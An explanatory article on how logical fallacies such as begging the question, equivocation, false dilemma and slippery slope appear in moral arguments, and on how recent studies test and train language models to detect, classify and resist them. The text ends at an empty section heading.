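# How well language models detect logical fallacies in moral arguments, and whether detection protects them

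## Fallacies, moral arguments and what a model can be asked to do

A fallacy is an argument that seems better than it is. Philosophers have named fallacies since Aristotle, and logic teachers still train students to spot them, hoping the students will then commit fewer. Researchers now set the same exercise for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People ask these models about abortion, punishment or what they owe their parents, and some of the arguments they include with their questions are bad. A model might name the flaw in such an argument when asked to, but still go along with the argument when nobody asks. Testing for this requires distinguishing several meanings of "recognising a fallacy", using a few terms from logic.

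### Arguments and fallacies

In logic, an argument is a group of statements in which some, the premises, offer support for another, the conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021), premises may guarantee the conclusion or only make it more probable or more acceptable. Deductive arguments aim to guarantee it. A deductive argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and it is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example that is valid but unsound: every toaster is made of gold, and anything made of gold is a time-travel device, so every toaster is a time-travel device. If the premises were true, the conclusion would have to be true as well, but toasters are not made of gold.

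A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. In another example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the premises are that every pope lives at the Vatican and that John Paul II lives there, and the conclusion is that he is a pope. All three statements were true in his lifetime, yet the argument is invalid. The same form could be used to conclude that the Earth is a basketball from the premises that basketballs are round and the Earth is round. An opponent of the death penalty can be right and argue badly, so a model is mistaken if it calls a moral claim false because someone argued for it badly.

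The pope argument commits a formal fallacy: the fault is visible in the pattern, and a reader can find it without knowing what a pope is. Few of the traditional fallacies are like that. Most are informal, which means that the reader has to understand the content to see the fault. It may lie in a word that shifts its meaning, or in a premise that has no bearing on the matter, as when someone attacks the person who makes a proposal and leaves the proposal alone (ad hominem). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* contains a short informal fallacy about ethics:

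> Capital punishment requires an act of murdering human beings. So, capital punishment is wrong.

Everyone in the dispute agrees that murder is wrong, but they disagree about whether an execution is murder or justified killing. The arguer treats that question as settled. This is begging the question, which means relying on a premise that no one who doubts the conclusion has reason to accept. The argument is valid once we add the unspoken premise that murder is wrong, so a check for validity would not detect the fallacy.

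The encyclopedia's working definition, "an argument that seems to be better than it really is", covers this case. An older definition, "an argument that seems valid but is not", doesn't cover it, and nearly all newer theories reject that definition. Specialists also dispute the word "seems". Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who treat fallacies as breaches of the rules for a reasonable discussion, leave appearances out of their definition because how an argument seems varies from person to person. If appearances counted, an argument would be a fallacy only for the readers it fooled. Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford use probability to measure an argument's strength, based on what the listener already believes and how far the evidence supports the claim. On their account, two arguments of the same type can differ widely in strength, and two people who start from different beliefs can disagree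 about the strength of the same argument.

These disputes matter for testing models, because a test needs an answer key with one label for each argument, and such a key is awkward to write if the right label depends on the audience. Whether an argument begs the question plainly does depend on the audience. Among people who already agree that executions are murder, the two lines above assume nothing that anyone would contest.

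### What makes an argument moral

An argument is moral if its conclusion states what someone ought to do or what is good. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 11 Summary*, a textbook study aid, describes the standard form as having at least one premise that states a general moral principle, at least one nonmoral claim, and a moral statement as the conclusion. People often leave the principle unstated. The summary recommends treating the argument as deductive and adding plausible premises that would make it valid, which is how the murder argument got its missing premise.

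"The Structure of Moral Reasoning", in Joan Callahan's textbook *Ethical Issues in Professional Life*, contains a second argument on the same subject: killing people is wrong; capital punishment is the killing of criminals; criminals are people; therefore capital punishment is wrong. This argument is also valid, and it states its principle explicitly. A supporter of executions can attack the first premise, for instance by pointing to self-defence, but she probably accepts it in most other cases, so the argument gives her something to answer. The murder version only restates the disputed judgement under another name. A careless reader could easily call both arguments fallacious or neither.

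Callahan's argument can serve as a sound counterpart to the murder argument, with a similar form and topic but without the flaw. "Sound" is meant more loosely here than in logic, where the argument would be sound only if killing people is always wrong. Moral philosophers have not settled on a theory that would tell us whether it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* describes a field in which utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on well-being, compete with followers of Kant, who start from duties, and with philosophers who recognise no true general principles at all. *Moral Arguments and Moral Relativism*, the introduction to a book on applied ethics, lists capital punishment, abortion and euthanasia among the most controversial issues in society. A test of moral reasoning therefore often lacks the answer key for its conclusions that a test of arithmetic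 has.

It doesn't follow that one moral argument is as good as another. In *Moral Arguments*, Foot (1958) took issue with the philosopher R. M. Hare, who had described a man listening to everything his adversary has to say and then simply rejecting the conclusion. Foot asked how he could. She argued that nobody can tell, without going into the details of each argument, that both sides will always have a position from which no one can dislodge them. Her question leaves room for a modest test, in which a reader can find that the murder argument gives a doubter no reason to change her mind and still leave open whether executions are wrong.

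Some labels remain uncertain because considerations that are irrelevant to a question of fact can be relevant to a question of what to do. Appeal to pity is on most lists of fallacies. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the suffering of a man's family during the Depression is no evidence that he did not embezzle paintings. But the same entry treats practical reasoning as the natural setting for such appeals, and how far sympathy should guide action depends partly on one's ethical views. Whether to forgive a debt may depend on how much the debtor has suffered. A dataset that labels every appeal to pity a fallacy will mislabel some reasonable moral arguments.

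### Four abilities

Someone can give a language model the two lines about murder as part of a prompt, which is the text the model responds to. The model's task depends on the rest of the prompt.

The simplest prompt is "Is the following argument fallacious? Answer yes or no." This tests **detection**, which means saying whether an argument is fallacious when asked. If the argument has the flaw, "yes" is correct and "no" is a miss. A fair test also includes arguments without the flaw, such as Callahan's, for which "yes" is a false alarm.

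**Classification** means naming, when asked, the fallacy an argument commits. An example prompt is "Which fallacy does this argument commit: ad hominem, appeal to emotion, false dilemma or begging the question?" The right answer is begging the question. A model that relied on the heated word "murder" might wrongly choose appeal to emotion, although it had just answered "yes". Because the prompt implies that the argument contains a fallacy, a high score doesn't measure how often the model reports fallacies in arguments that have none.

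In **unprompted recognition**, the model points out a fallacy in conversation without being asked to look for one. Suppose a student preparing for a school debate writes that executions are wrong because they are murder, and asks for a stronger closing line. The model succeeds if it also tells her that her opponents will deny that executions are murder, so she first needs to give a reason for thinking they are. It need not use the term "begging the question". It fails if it only polishes the line, or if it replies that the death penalty deters crime, because that disputes her conclusion without addressing the flaw in her argument.

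Niu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, call this ability fallacy awareness and test it in invented Chinese dialogues. They count a reply as aware if it states that there is a fallacy, names the type, or explains what is wrong with the reasoning in that dialogue. One example reply counts as aware because it objects that a sample of ten cannot represent a whole market. Another counts as unaware because it takes a farmer's praise of his apples and some customer feedback at face value and concludes that buying in bulk is rational.

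A model shows **resistance** when a fallacious argument does not change its answer. To test this, a user asks the model a question, presents the argument, and then asks the question again. For example, the user might ask whether capital punishment is ever permissible. The model's answer, or moral verdict, might be that it is permissible for the gravest crimes. The user then presents the murder argument and repeats the question. The model has resisted if its verdict stays the same, but not if it now answers that capital punishment is never permissible because executions are murder. The tester does not judge whether the verdict is right. If a model condemned capital punishment from the start, the tester would need to use a bad argument in favor of it instead. A model that never changed its answer would pass every time, so the test is informative only alongside good arguments that ought to have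 some effect.

A model can resist a fallacy without recognising it. In a dialogue that Niu and colleagues describe, a model plays the advocate in a discussion of whether high schools should teach philosophy. The opponent remarks that someone without systematic philosophical education can hardly take a correct view of the issue, an ad hominem attack. When an interviewer asks whether the model would abandon the proposal, it answers "no" and cites the advantages of teaching philosophy. It never points out that the opponent attacked its schooling and did not address its case. This answer would pass a test of resistance but fail a test of unprompted recognition. The paper's abstract presents perceiving and resisting fallacies as one capacity, but the scoring rule counts only perceiving them.

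Results for any of the four abilities also depend on the prompt and the kind of model. A zero-shot test gives the model instructions but no worked examples. *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026), which deals with classification, compares prompts with and without such examples, and also tries adding patterns that a model has extracted from fallacious arguments. A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. Niu and colleagues compare one such model, DeepSeek-R1, with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training data but not the extra training in reasoning.

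### Keeping score

Researchers measure detection by comparing a model's answers with the answer key. The counts below are invented and assume a test with 100 fallacious and 100 sound arguments.

| | Model answers "fallacious" | Model answers "not fallacious" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallacious arguments | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound arguments | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

Precision is the share of arguments flagged by the model that are fallacious (80 of 110, or 73%). Recall is the share of fallacious arguments that the model flags (80 of 100, or 80%). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which stays close to the lower figure when they are far apart. Here it is 76%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound arguments that the model flags as fallacious (30 of 100, or 30%). For classification, researchers commonly calculate precision,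 recall and F1 for each type of fallacy and then average over the types.

A model that labels too many arguments fallacious can still have a misleadingly high F1. A program that answered "fallacious" to all 200 arguments would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 67%. Only its false alarm rate, also 100%, would reveal the problem. Precision also depends on the mix of arguments. If the model in the table were used on a forum where only 50 of every 1,000 arguments were fallacious, at the same rates it would catch 40 of them and wrongly flag 285 sound arguments, so only about one flag in eight would be correct. The philosopher David Hitchcock has described a similar problem in people. He has argued against building courses on reasoning around fallacies, because students who learn the list tend to become overly critical and find fallacies where there are none.

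The detection scores that Niu and colleagues report show how much a test depends on including sound arguments. For GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, they report a precision of 94.29%, a recall of 94.29% and an F1 of 97.06%. These figures cannot all be correct, because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the harmonic mean of two equal numbers is that same number. A recall of 94.29% gives an F1 of 97.06% if precision is 100%, and the figures for the other four models fit the same pattern. Precision must be 100% if every argument in the test is fallacious, because no sound argument can be wrongly flagged. That is the most likely explanation, and if it is right, a program that answered "fallacious" to everything would have had a perfect score.

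## Equivocation and begging the question in moral arguments

Equivocation means using one word in two senses so that the premises seem to support the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example: death is the end of life, and happiness is the end of life, so death is happiness. "End" means the point at which life stops in the first premise and life's purpose in the second. Aristotle thought that ambiguous words were the most common source of deceptive arguments. He reasoned that there are more things than names, so some names have to stand for several things, and inexperienced listeners miss the change in meaning.

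A reader can test for equivocation by using one sense of the suspect word throughout the argument and checking whether the premises are true and the conclusion follows. If "end" means stopping point throughout, the conclusion follows, but the second premise is false, since happiness is not the moment at which life stops. If "end" means purpose throughout, the first premise is false. Both premises are plausible only if the word changes meaning between them, and then the conclusion doesn't follow. The test has to include this mixed reading, because an argument with a plainly false premise also fails whichever sense is used throughout, even if it doesn't equivocate.

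The murder argument about capital punishment begged the question. The test for that fault is whether someone who doubts the conclusion could accept the premise on other grounds. The encyclopedia quotes a nineteenth-century example from Richard Whately, in which unbounded freedom of speech must benefit the state because it is in the community's interest that everyone may express their sentiments without limit. The premise restates the conclusion, so a defender of censorship has no grounds for accepting it. The inference is valid, so the encyclopedia classes begging the question as an epistemic fallacy, a failure to give anyone a reason for belief, rather than a logical one.

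### Warren on "human being"

One short argument about abortion can show both faults, depending on how a reader takes two words. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren, who defended abortion, analysed it in a much-reprinted essay. In slightly different words from hers, it runs:

1. Killing innocent human beings is wrong.
2. Fetuses are innocent human beings.
3. So killing fetuses is wrong.

Warren (1973), in *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion*, distinguished two senses of "human being": a member of the species (the genetic sense) and a full member of the moral community, the set of beings with full and equal moral rights (the moral sense). She argued that shifting between these senses hides the flaw in the traditional argument against abortion.

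| Sense of "human being" | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Does 3 follow? | Fault, according to Warren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral in both premises | Self-evident | The point in dispute | Yes | Premise 2 begs the question |
| Genetic in both premises | The point in dispute | True | Yes | Premise 1 begs the question |
| Moral in 1, genetic in 2 | Self-evident | True | No | Equivocation |

If "human" has its moral sense throughout, premise 1 means that it is wrong to kill innocent beings with full moral rights, which hardly anyone denies (Warren sets aside exceptions such as killing one person to save many). But premise 2 then means that fetuses have full moral rights, which someone who thinks abortion permissible will usually deny. If the word has its genetic sense throughout, premise 2 is a fact of biology, but premise 1 means that it is wrong to kill any innocent member of the species at any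 stage of development, which already covers fetuses. If premise 1 uses the moral sense and premise 2 the genetic sense, both sides accept the premises, but the conclusion doesn't follow because nothing in them connects belonging to the species with having full moral rights.

Warren was responding to John Noonan, a Catholic opponent of abortion, who had pointed to the fetus's full human genetic code and its potential for rational thought. She objected that he gave no argument that whatever is genetically human is also human in the moral sense. An opponent could answer her by supplying that argument.

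One way to support premise 1 is to start from newborn babies and people with severe cognitive disabilities. Most people believe that killing them is as wrong as killing anyone else. Yet a newborn cannot reason or communicate as an adult can, so its right to life must come from something other than those abilities, possibly from membership of the human species. Someone who is undecided about abortion may well find this persuasive, because her belief about newborns does not depend on a view about fetuses. "Human being" can then keep its genetic sense in both premises, and premise 1 has support that a doubter could accept, so the argument neither equivocates nor begs the question. It may still be a bad argument if species membership does not explain why killing a newborn is wrong.

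Warren thought it did not. In a 1982 postscript, she conceded that a newborn is not much more like a person than a fetus is just before birth. She still thought killing a newborn was wrong, because newborns are very close to being persons and because other people are usually willing to adopt a child whose parents do not want it. She also imagined an explorer who meets intelligent aliens and has to decide whether they have full moral rights. The example is good evidence that a being need not be human to have such rights, but her opponent only needs to claim that being human is enough. The two sides then disagree about which explanation is better, and neither can settle that disagreement by naming a fallacy.

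The University of Maryland's course notes on the essay, *Mary Anne Warren*, call the disputed premises "questionable", which is milder than Warren's own criticism. It is also the safer word, because somebody may be able to give the defence the premises need, and a premise begs the question only if no such defence is available to a doubter.

Warren's own case has a similar problem. She argued that only persons have full moral rights and that a fetus is not a person. She listed five traits as central to being a person (consciousness, reasoning, self-motivated activity, communication and self-awareness) and held that a being with none of them is certainly not one. But she also wrote that "person" is in part a moral concept. If "person" means a being with enough of those traits, her opponent will dispute that only persons have full rights, and if it means a being with full rights, he will dispute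 that a fetus is not a person. Warren replied that the link between personhood and rights should be obvious to both sides on reflection, but admitted that she did not know what further arguments would convince someone who rejected her criteria. *Mary Anne Warren and the Boundaries of the Moral Community* (Furlan, 2022) contrasts her confidence that the matter can be demonstrated with the views of more cautious philosophers.

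### "Selfish" and "murder"

Psychological egoism is the view that people always act selfishly. A common argument for it is that people always do what they most want to do, and that doing what you want is selfish. If "selfish" just means acting on one's own desires, the conclusion follows, but it is uninteresting because it counts people as selfish even when what they most want is to relieve a stranger's pain. If "selfish" has its ordinary sense of putting one's own benefit before other people's, the second premise is false, because someone who most wants to relieve a stranger's pain can do so without being selfish. The egoist needs the first sense to make the premise true and the second to make the conclusion interesting, so the word changes meaning between premise and conclusion. An egoist who instead offered evidence that people always aim at their own benefit would not be equivocating.

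*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) reprints a passage on the same confusion from the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on virtue ethics. A critic objects that a virtuous woman who gives gladly "is only doing what she wants to do and hence is being selfish". By that reasoning, a greedy woman who has to force herself to give is the more generous of the two.

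"Murder" can also beg the question, because its meaning includes the judgment that the killing was wrong. LibreTexts' *Everyday Arguments* describes it as a moral term for an especially wrongful kind of killing. In the related chapter *Common Arguments about Abortion*, Nobis and Grob list "the murder of an unborn baby or child" among the common definitions of abortion. Anyone who accepts that definition has accepted that abortion is wrong before hearing an argument. "Murder" also has a legal sense, unlawful killing. Where the law permits executions, "executions are murder" is false in the legal sense and begs the question in the moral sense. An arguer who moves from one sense to the other equivocates.

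### Does every valid argument beg the question?

*Question-Begging Arguments* (2019) quotes a loose definition on which an argument begs the question if its conclusion is "taken for granted in the premises". Read literally, this would make every valid argument question-begging, including every proof in geometry, because anyone who accepts all the premises of a valid argument is already committed to its conclusion.

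Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, in a 1999 article, avoided this result by separating arguments from their uses. *Two Accounts of Begging the Question* (Ritola, 2009) explains that Sinnott-Armstrong treats an argument as just a set of premises paired with a conclusion. Begging the question is a fault in how someone uses an argument, such as to prove or explain a claim. An arguer begs the question if her belief in a premise depends on her belief in the conclusion, or on her reason for believing the conclusion. It doesn't matter whether the premises logically contain the conclusion. For example, someone can know that killing people is wrong and that criminals are people without having connected the two, and an argument that connects them can change her mind about executions.

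So the same words can beg the question when one person says them but not when another does. Ritola's example is "Jones is a man who has never married; therefore Jones is a bachelor." One speaker learned from municipal registers that Jones never married, so his argument does not beg the question. A second speaker guessed from Jones's appearance that he was a bachelor and inferred that he had never married. He has since forgotten the guess, and now offers the belief that Jones never married as proof that Jones is a bachelor. The murder argument can vary in the same way. One opponent of executions calls them murder only because she already thinks them wrong. Another calls them murder because a prisoner in a cell threatens nobody, so killing him cannot count as defence. The second opponent has a reason that a doubter could weigh, but only if she states it.

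John Biro, another philosopher Ritola discusses, looks only at the propositions. On his account, an argument begs the question if nobody could justifiably believe some premise without first being justified in believing the conclusion, however the arguer came to believe that premise. Ritola thinks both accounts are needed. He imagines two philosophers who do not yet believe in God. They consider the argument that God exists because one clearly perceives this, in a situation where perception is trustworthy only if God exists. Neither has based any belief on the conclusion, yet both can see that the premise is useless to them.

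A person who labels arguments for a dataset usually has only the text and cannot find out how the writer came by a belief. It is therefore more workable to ask whether someone who doubts the conclusion could accept the premises, though the answer varies with the audience. Judith Thomson, in an essay that Warren discusses, granted for the sake of argument that a fetus has a full right to life. She compared pregnancy to waking up connected to a famous violinist, a stranger who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months, and argued that you may disconnect yourself. A reader who shares Thomson's view can accept that fetuses are human beings in the moral sense and still doubt that abortion is wrong. Premise 2 does not beg the question for that reader, who disputes whether premise 1 holds in a case like pregnancy.

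### Premises that the arguer leaves out

Both tests apply to the whole argument, which people rarely state. In an example from Fallacy Files' *Begging the Question*, Helen Alvaré argues that abortion is a public matter because whether one human being may fatally harm another can never be a private question. Her argument needs an unstated premise, that an abortion is a case of one human being fatally harming another. Once a reader adds that premise, Warren's distinction applies to it. If "human being" is used in the genetic sense, a defender of abortion may well accept the premise, but she will deny that every such harm is a public matter. If it is used in the moral sense, she will deny the added premise.

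The choice of a missing premise can also change the label. The mixed reading of the abortion argument uses the moral sense in premise 1 and the genetic sense in premise 2. Adding the premise that every member of the human species has full moral rights makes the argument valid and removes the equivocation, because the new premise openly connects the two senses. The argument then begs the question if only the conviction that abortion is wrong supports the new premise, but it commits neither fallacy if the reasoning about newborns supports it. Three annotators could therefore reconstruct the same three lines differently and defend three different labels.

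### How well models reconstruct moral arguments

In July 2026, Kierans and colleagues published a test of twelve language models on this kind of reconstruction. The arguments came from three Stanford Encyclopedia articles, on consequentialism (which judges acts by their results), deontology (which starts from duties and rights) and virtue ethics. A language model, Qwen3.7-Max, extracted them and wrote out their premises and conclusions. Expert review then removed about a third, either because the paraphrase was unfaithful or because the premises did not justify the conclusion or made it trivial. The remaining arguments are therefore good ones, so the test measures a skill needed for finding fallacies but contains no fallacies.

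A forward question gives the model the premises and asks for the conclusion, and a backward question does the reverse. The example forward prompt has three premises: if only pleasure and pain mattered, it would be irrational to refuse a machine that guaranteed maximum pleasure; refusing it is not irrational; and the refusal makes sense because friendship and knowledge have value of their own. The expected conclusion is that pleasure is not the only thing of intrinsic value. In the first round of tests, every question came with a passage from the encyclopedia. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared the answers with the reference list. Precision is the share of the tested model's claims that match the list, and recall is the share of the list that the tested model recovered.

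The twelve models' F1 scores ranged from 0.39 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.51 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model did better on backward questions than on forward ones, by about 0.08 on average. Kierans and colleagues suspected that the models were declining to engage with theories they were biased against, but found no refusals when they read Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning. The model often listed three to six conclusions where the reference had one, which lowered its precision. It also split compound claims. If the reference conclusion was that deception and promise-breaking are both wrong, and the model listed these as separate claims, the judge could match neither and the score was zero. Some of its other conclusions were more general than the reference.

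Kierans and colleagues then varied the prompt for five models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The largest gain came on backward questions, from telling the model how many premises the argument had. They give these F1 scores for four of the models:

| Model | Asked for all premises | Told the number of premises |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.519 | 0.679 |
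| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.510 | 0.662 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.488 | 0.665 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.461 | 0.604 |

In a separate experiment, Kierans and colleagues added a paragraph to the prompt that explained what counts as an argument and said that the conclusion need not appear word for word in the passage. When the prompt also named the moral theory, the added paragraph raised F1 by 0.07 for GPT-5.1, 0.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.11 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's score barely changed. With the best prompt for each model, all five models scored 0.65 to 0.68, but this range overstates their performance because Kierans and colleagues picked the prompts after seeing the results. When they gave every model the same improved instructions, which explained the scoring and stated the number of premises on backward questions, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58.

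They conclude that format and framing account for a large share of the low scores. The explanatory paragraph is good evidence for this, since it contains no information about the particular argument. Supplying the number of premises, however, does part of the task for the model, because someone who reads an argument in a newspaper has to work out how many premises it needs. Some of the gain in the table therefore comes from help with the task, and a model that needs this help has a real weakness.

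Nobody can tell from these figures how large the remaining weakness is. Kierans and colleagues have no scores from human experts for comparison, and the judge agreed only moderately with a human rater (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The arguments are also famous, and the models had apparently learned them in training. When the researchers removed the encyclopedia passage from forward questions, scores barely fell and often rose, with gains of 0.13 to 0.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Such prior learning would not be available for an argument that a user has just made up. The test does include the passage about the supposedly selfish giver, but the reference answer leaves out the play on "doing what she wants" and reconstructs a later point about virtues that benefit others, so a model could get full marks without detecting the change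 in the meaning of "selfish".

### Training on reconstruction

Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, tried to teach the skill. They first built an automatic system for reconstructing arguments of any kind. It checks an argument for fallacies, writes out the stated and unstated premises, and translates the result into formal logic so that a program called a SAT solver can check whether the conclusion follows. A language model then judges whether the reconstruction is accurate, complete and free of unnecessary premises. If the reconstruction fails a check, the system tries again.

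Without such a system, models often left gaps. When Ryu and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 for reconstructions, without extended reasoning, 59.2% were valid. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting reached 80.8%. The system reached 100%, as expected, since it sends invalid attempts back. Its advantage in faithfulness to the original text was much smaller. Excluding ties, the judge preferred GPT-5.2's version in 48.8% of comparisons.

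A validity check cannot detect question-begging or equivocation. A question-begging argument is already valid, and an equivocating one passes if the translation gives both senses of "human being" the same symbol. Ryu and colleagues also make non-deductive arguments valid by adding a premise of the form "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true". Adding such a premise to an equivocating argument would make it valid without exposing the change in meaning. The system has to catch these flaws in the first step, when it looks for fallacies, or someone has to catch them later by examining the premises one by one.

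With this system, Ryu and colleagues produced a dataset of 3,175 reconstructed arguments from debating handbooks, newspaper columns and language models. The arguments averaged about eight premises, and about 41% of the premises were unstated in the original. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, on the reconstructions and then on each of seven other tasks, which included rating the quality of arguments, picking out a missing premise and legal reasoning. Both models did better on all seven tasks than when trained on the tasks alone, with gains from 0.3 to 11.3 percentage points, the largest in legal reasoning. Results were more mixed for instruction-tuned models that received no further training on the tasks. Qwen3-4B-Instruct improved on five of the seven but fell from 65.4% to 61.8% in legal reasoning.

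The dataset includes 297 arguments written to be fallacious, but Ryu and colleagues left them out of the training because including them lowered the scores. They attribute this to the seven tasks, which mostly contain arguments without fallacies. The models were therefore trained on arguments meant to be good, so their gains are weak evidence that they would detect a word changing meaning from one premise to the next.

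## False dilemmas and slippery slopes in moral arguments

A reader can detect equivocation or begging the question largely by examining an argument's wording and asking what a doubter would accept. Recognising a false dilemma or a slippery slope also requires knowing which options people have, or what is likely to happen if they take one.

### The missing option

A false dilemma presents some options as the only ones when others exist. Here is one about the death penalty:

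1. Either we leave murderers free to kill again or we execute them.
2. We must not leave them free to kill again.
3. So we must execute them.

The argument has the form "A or B; not A; so B", which logicians call disjunctive syllogism. The form is valid, because if there were only two options and one were forbidden, only the other would remain. The fault is in the first premise, which omits imprisonment.

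In *The Distinction Between False Dilemma and False Disjunctive Syllogism*, Tomić (2021) discusses this argument: either the physician should prescribe pills or the symptoms will remain; the symptoms will not remain; so the physician should prescribe pills. Tomić responds by adding options to the first premise, such as regular exercise or coaching to reduce stress. Those might help someone whose headaches come from overwork, but they won't cure bacterial pneumonia. So the same argument can be fallacious for one patient and reasonable for another.

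Philosophers disagree about whether the missing option makes such an argument formally faulty. Conces and Walters (2023) proposed writing the option into the premise and testing the result. "A or B or C; not A; so B" is invalid because C may be true instead, so they concluded that false dilemma is a formal fallacy. Tomić (2024), in *Is False Dilemma Really a Formal Fallacy?*, replied that the longer argument is a different argument and that the original is still valid. The same procedure would also classify good arguments as fallacies. "If it rains or snows, the match is off; it will rain or snow; so the match is off" becomes invalid if someone changes the second premise to "it will rain, snow or be sunny". Tomić's reply is convincing, because no rule of logic supplies the missing option. Recognizing it takes knowledge of the world, such as knowing that prisons exist.

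A definition of fallacy that considers only whether the conclusion follows will therefore miss false dilemmas. *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared seven ways of prompting language models to classify fallacies. One prompt used an earlier definition of a fallacy as an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion. It asked the model to extract the premises and conclusion, judge whether the premises entailed the conclusion, and then name the fallacy. This prompt did worst, with an average rank of 5.84, while the other six averaged between 4.13 and 4.90. The models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and five smaller ones) are now old. The ranking also covers all types of fallacy, so it doesn't show that false dilemmas caused the poor result. But even a perfect reasoner who applied that definition would not classify the death-penalty argument as a fallacy,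 because its premises entail its conclusion.

Sometimes the arguer overlooks the option of doing both things, as a country can in this example from Tomić's 2021 article: we allow immigration at the present level, or we help refugees near the conflict zones; we help refugees near the conflict zones; so we do not allow immigration at the present level. This argument has a different form, "A or B; B; so not A", which is invalid unless "or" means "one or the other but not both".

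An arguer can also list every option and still mislead by leaving out some consequences. In Tomić's 2024 example, schools are going to teach either emotional literacy or the virtues, and the arguer mentions only that the first would cost a lot of money and the second would require extensive changes to the curriculum. The arguer leaves out that the first may also reduce suffering and the second may reduce aggression. Tomić classes this as a kind of false dilemma, although no option is missing. In the 2021 article, Tomić reserves that name for arguments that draw a consequence from each option, as this one does, and calls the death-penalty type an "unsound disjunctive syllogism". Many textbooks use "false dilemma" for both, and some call the fallacy "false dichotomy" or "either-or". Two datasets can therefore use the same label for different things.

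### Stipulated options and real ones

Moral philosophers often limit the options on purpose. In the trolley case, which Philippa Foot introduced in the 1960s, the driver of a runaway tram can stay on a track where he will kill five workers or steer onto another where he will kill one. Someone might argue:

> Either the driver kills the five or he steers and kills the one. He must not kill the five. So he must steer.

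The first premise is true in the thought experiment because Foot stipulated it. Someone who asks why the driver doesn't brake has changed the case and avoided its question, which is whether saving more people can justify killing someone. That question is still open, and an opponent can attack the second premise, for instance by denying that the driver must avoid killing the five if the only way to do so is to steer at someone else.

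If a lawyer said the same words at an inquiry into a real accident, and the tram had a working emergency brake, the first premise would be false and the argument would be a false dilemma. It would not be one if the brake had failed and the driver had no time to warn anyone.

People also use thought experiments to defend real policies. In a familiar one, an officer must either torture a prisoner or let a hidden bomb kill hundreds of people. A reader may agree that torture would be right in that case and still object when a government applies the conclusion to its own prisoners. Real police can search and evacuate buildings, and they rarely know that the prisoner has the information or that torture would make him reveal it. Anyone who applies the conclusion to a real situation has to show that the situation also offers only two options.

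A language model has to make the same distinction. If a user describes the trolley case and asks for a verdict, suggesting that someone use the brake is unhelpful. But a user who writes that she must either lie to her dying father about his illness or break his heart may have overlooked an option, such as asking him how much he wants to know.

### Three kinds of slope

Someone making a slippery slope argument opposes a step because it would supposedly lead to a bad outcome. The argument is fallacious if they do not adequately support the links between the step and the outcome. Stancu (2024), in *Where Do Slippery Slopes Live*, finds little agreement among specialists beyond a minimal description like this one. The philosopher Douglas Walton divided slippery slope arguments into those about causes, precedents, or vague concepts, and a fourth type that combines the others.

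A causal slope predicts a chain of events. One of Stancu's examples is the argument that legalising cannabis will eventually increase the use of cocaine or heroin, so cannabis should stay illegal. Figures on drug use before and after legalisation would help test this prediction.

Someone who argues from a precedent slope worries that accepting a reason in one case will commit people to accepting it in the next. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, ask what would prevent us from censoring legitimate political dissent if we denied free speech to a neo-Nazi organisation. A critic can answer with a relevant difference, for example that the organisation incites violence and ordinary dissenters do not. Stancu quotes a campaign group that asked which logical arguments could stop incest and bestiality once society accepted same-sex marriage. Stancu gives M. D. Hinton's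 reply that marriage law already requires two consenting adults who are not close relatives. Admitting same-sex couples leaves that requirement in place, so the slope has a stopping point.

The third kind relies on a word without a clear boundary. An example from Corner and colleagues, about abortion, starts from the premises that killing a sentient being is wrong and that a fetus is sentient at birth. One second cannot make it sentient, the argument goes, so it was also sentient a second before birth, and a second before that, back to conception. The argument doesn't depend on a prediction. It resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, although removing all of them does.

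A slippery slope argument can fail even when every step looks safe, because small doubts add up. Suppose an argument starts with a sentient fetus just before birth and works back to conception one second at a time, claiming at each step that the fetus was also sentient a second earlier. Pregnancy lasts about 23 million seconds from conception. If the chance of error at each step is one in a million, multiplying over all the steps gives a probability of about one in ten billion that every step holds. The chain therefore gives almost no support to the conclusion that sentience begins at conception, though the conclusion may have other support.

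Real disputes often mix the three kinds of slippery slope argument. An opponent of voluntary euthanasia may say that "terminally ill" is vague, that each exception will become a precedent, and that doctors will grow used to ending lives. Specialists disagree about which arguments count as slippery slopes. Corner and colleagues include an argument only if it claims that people will come to regard the bad outcome as acceptable. Their definition covers the argument that legal cannabis will soften attitudes until cocaine is legal too, but not the argument that legal cannabis will cause more lung disease. Hinton would exclude all causal arguments because he considers them ordinary arguments from consequences.

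### Probability and harm

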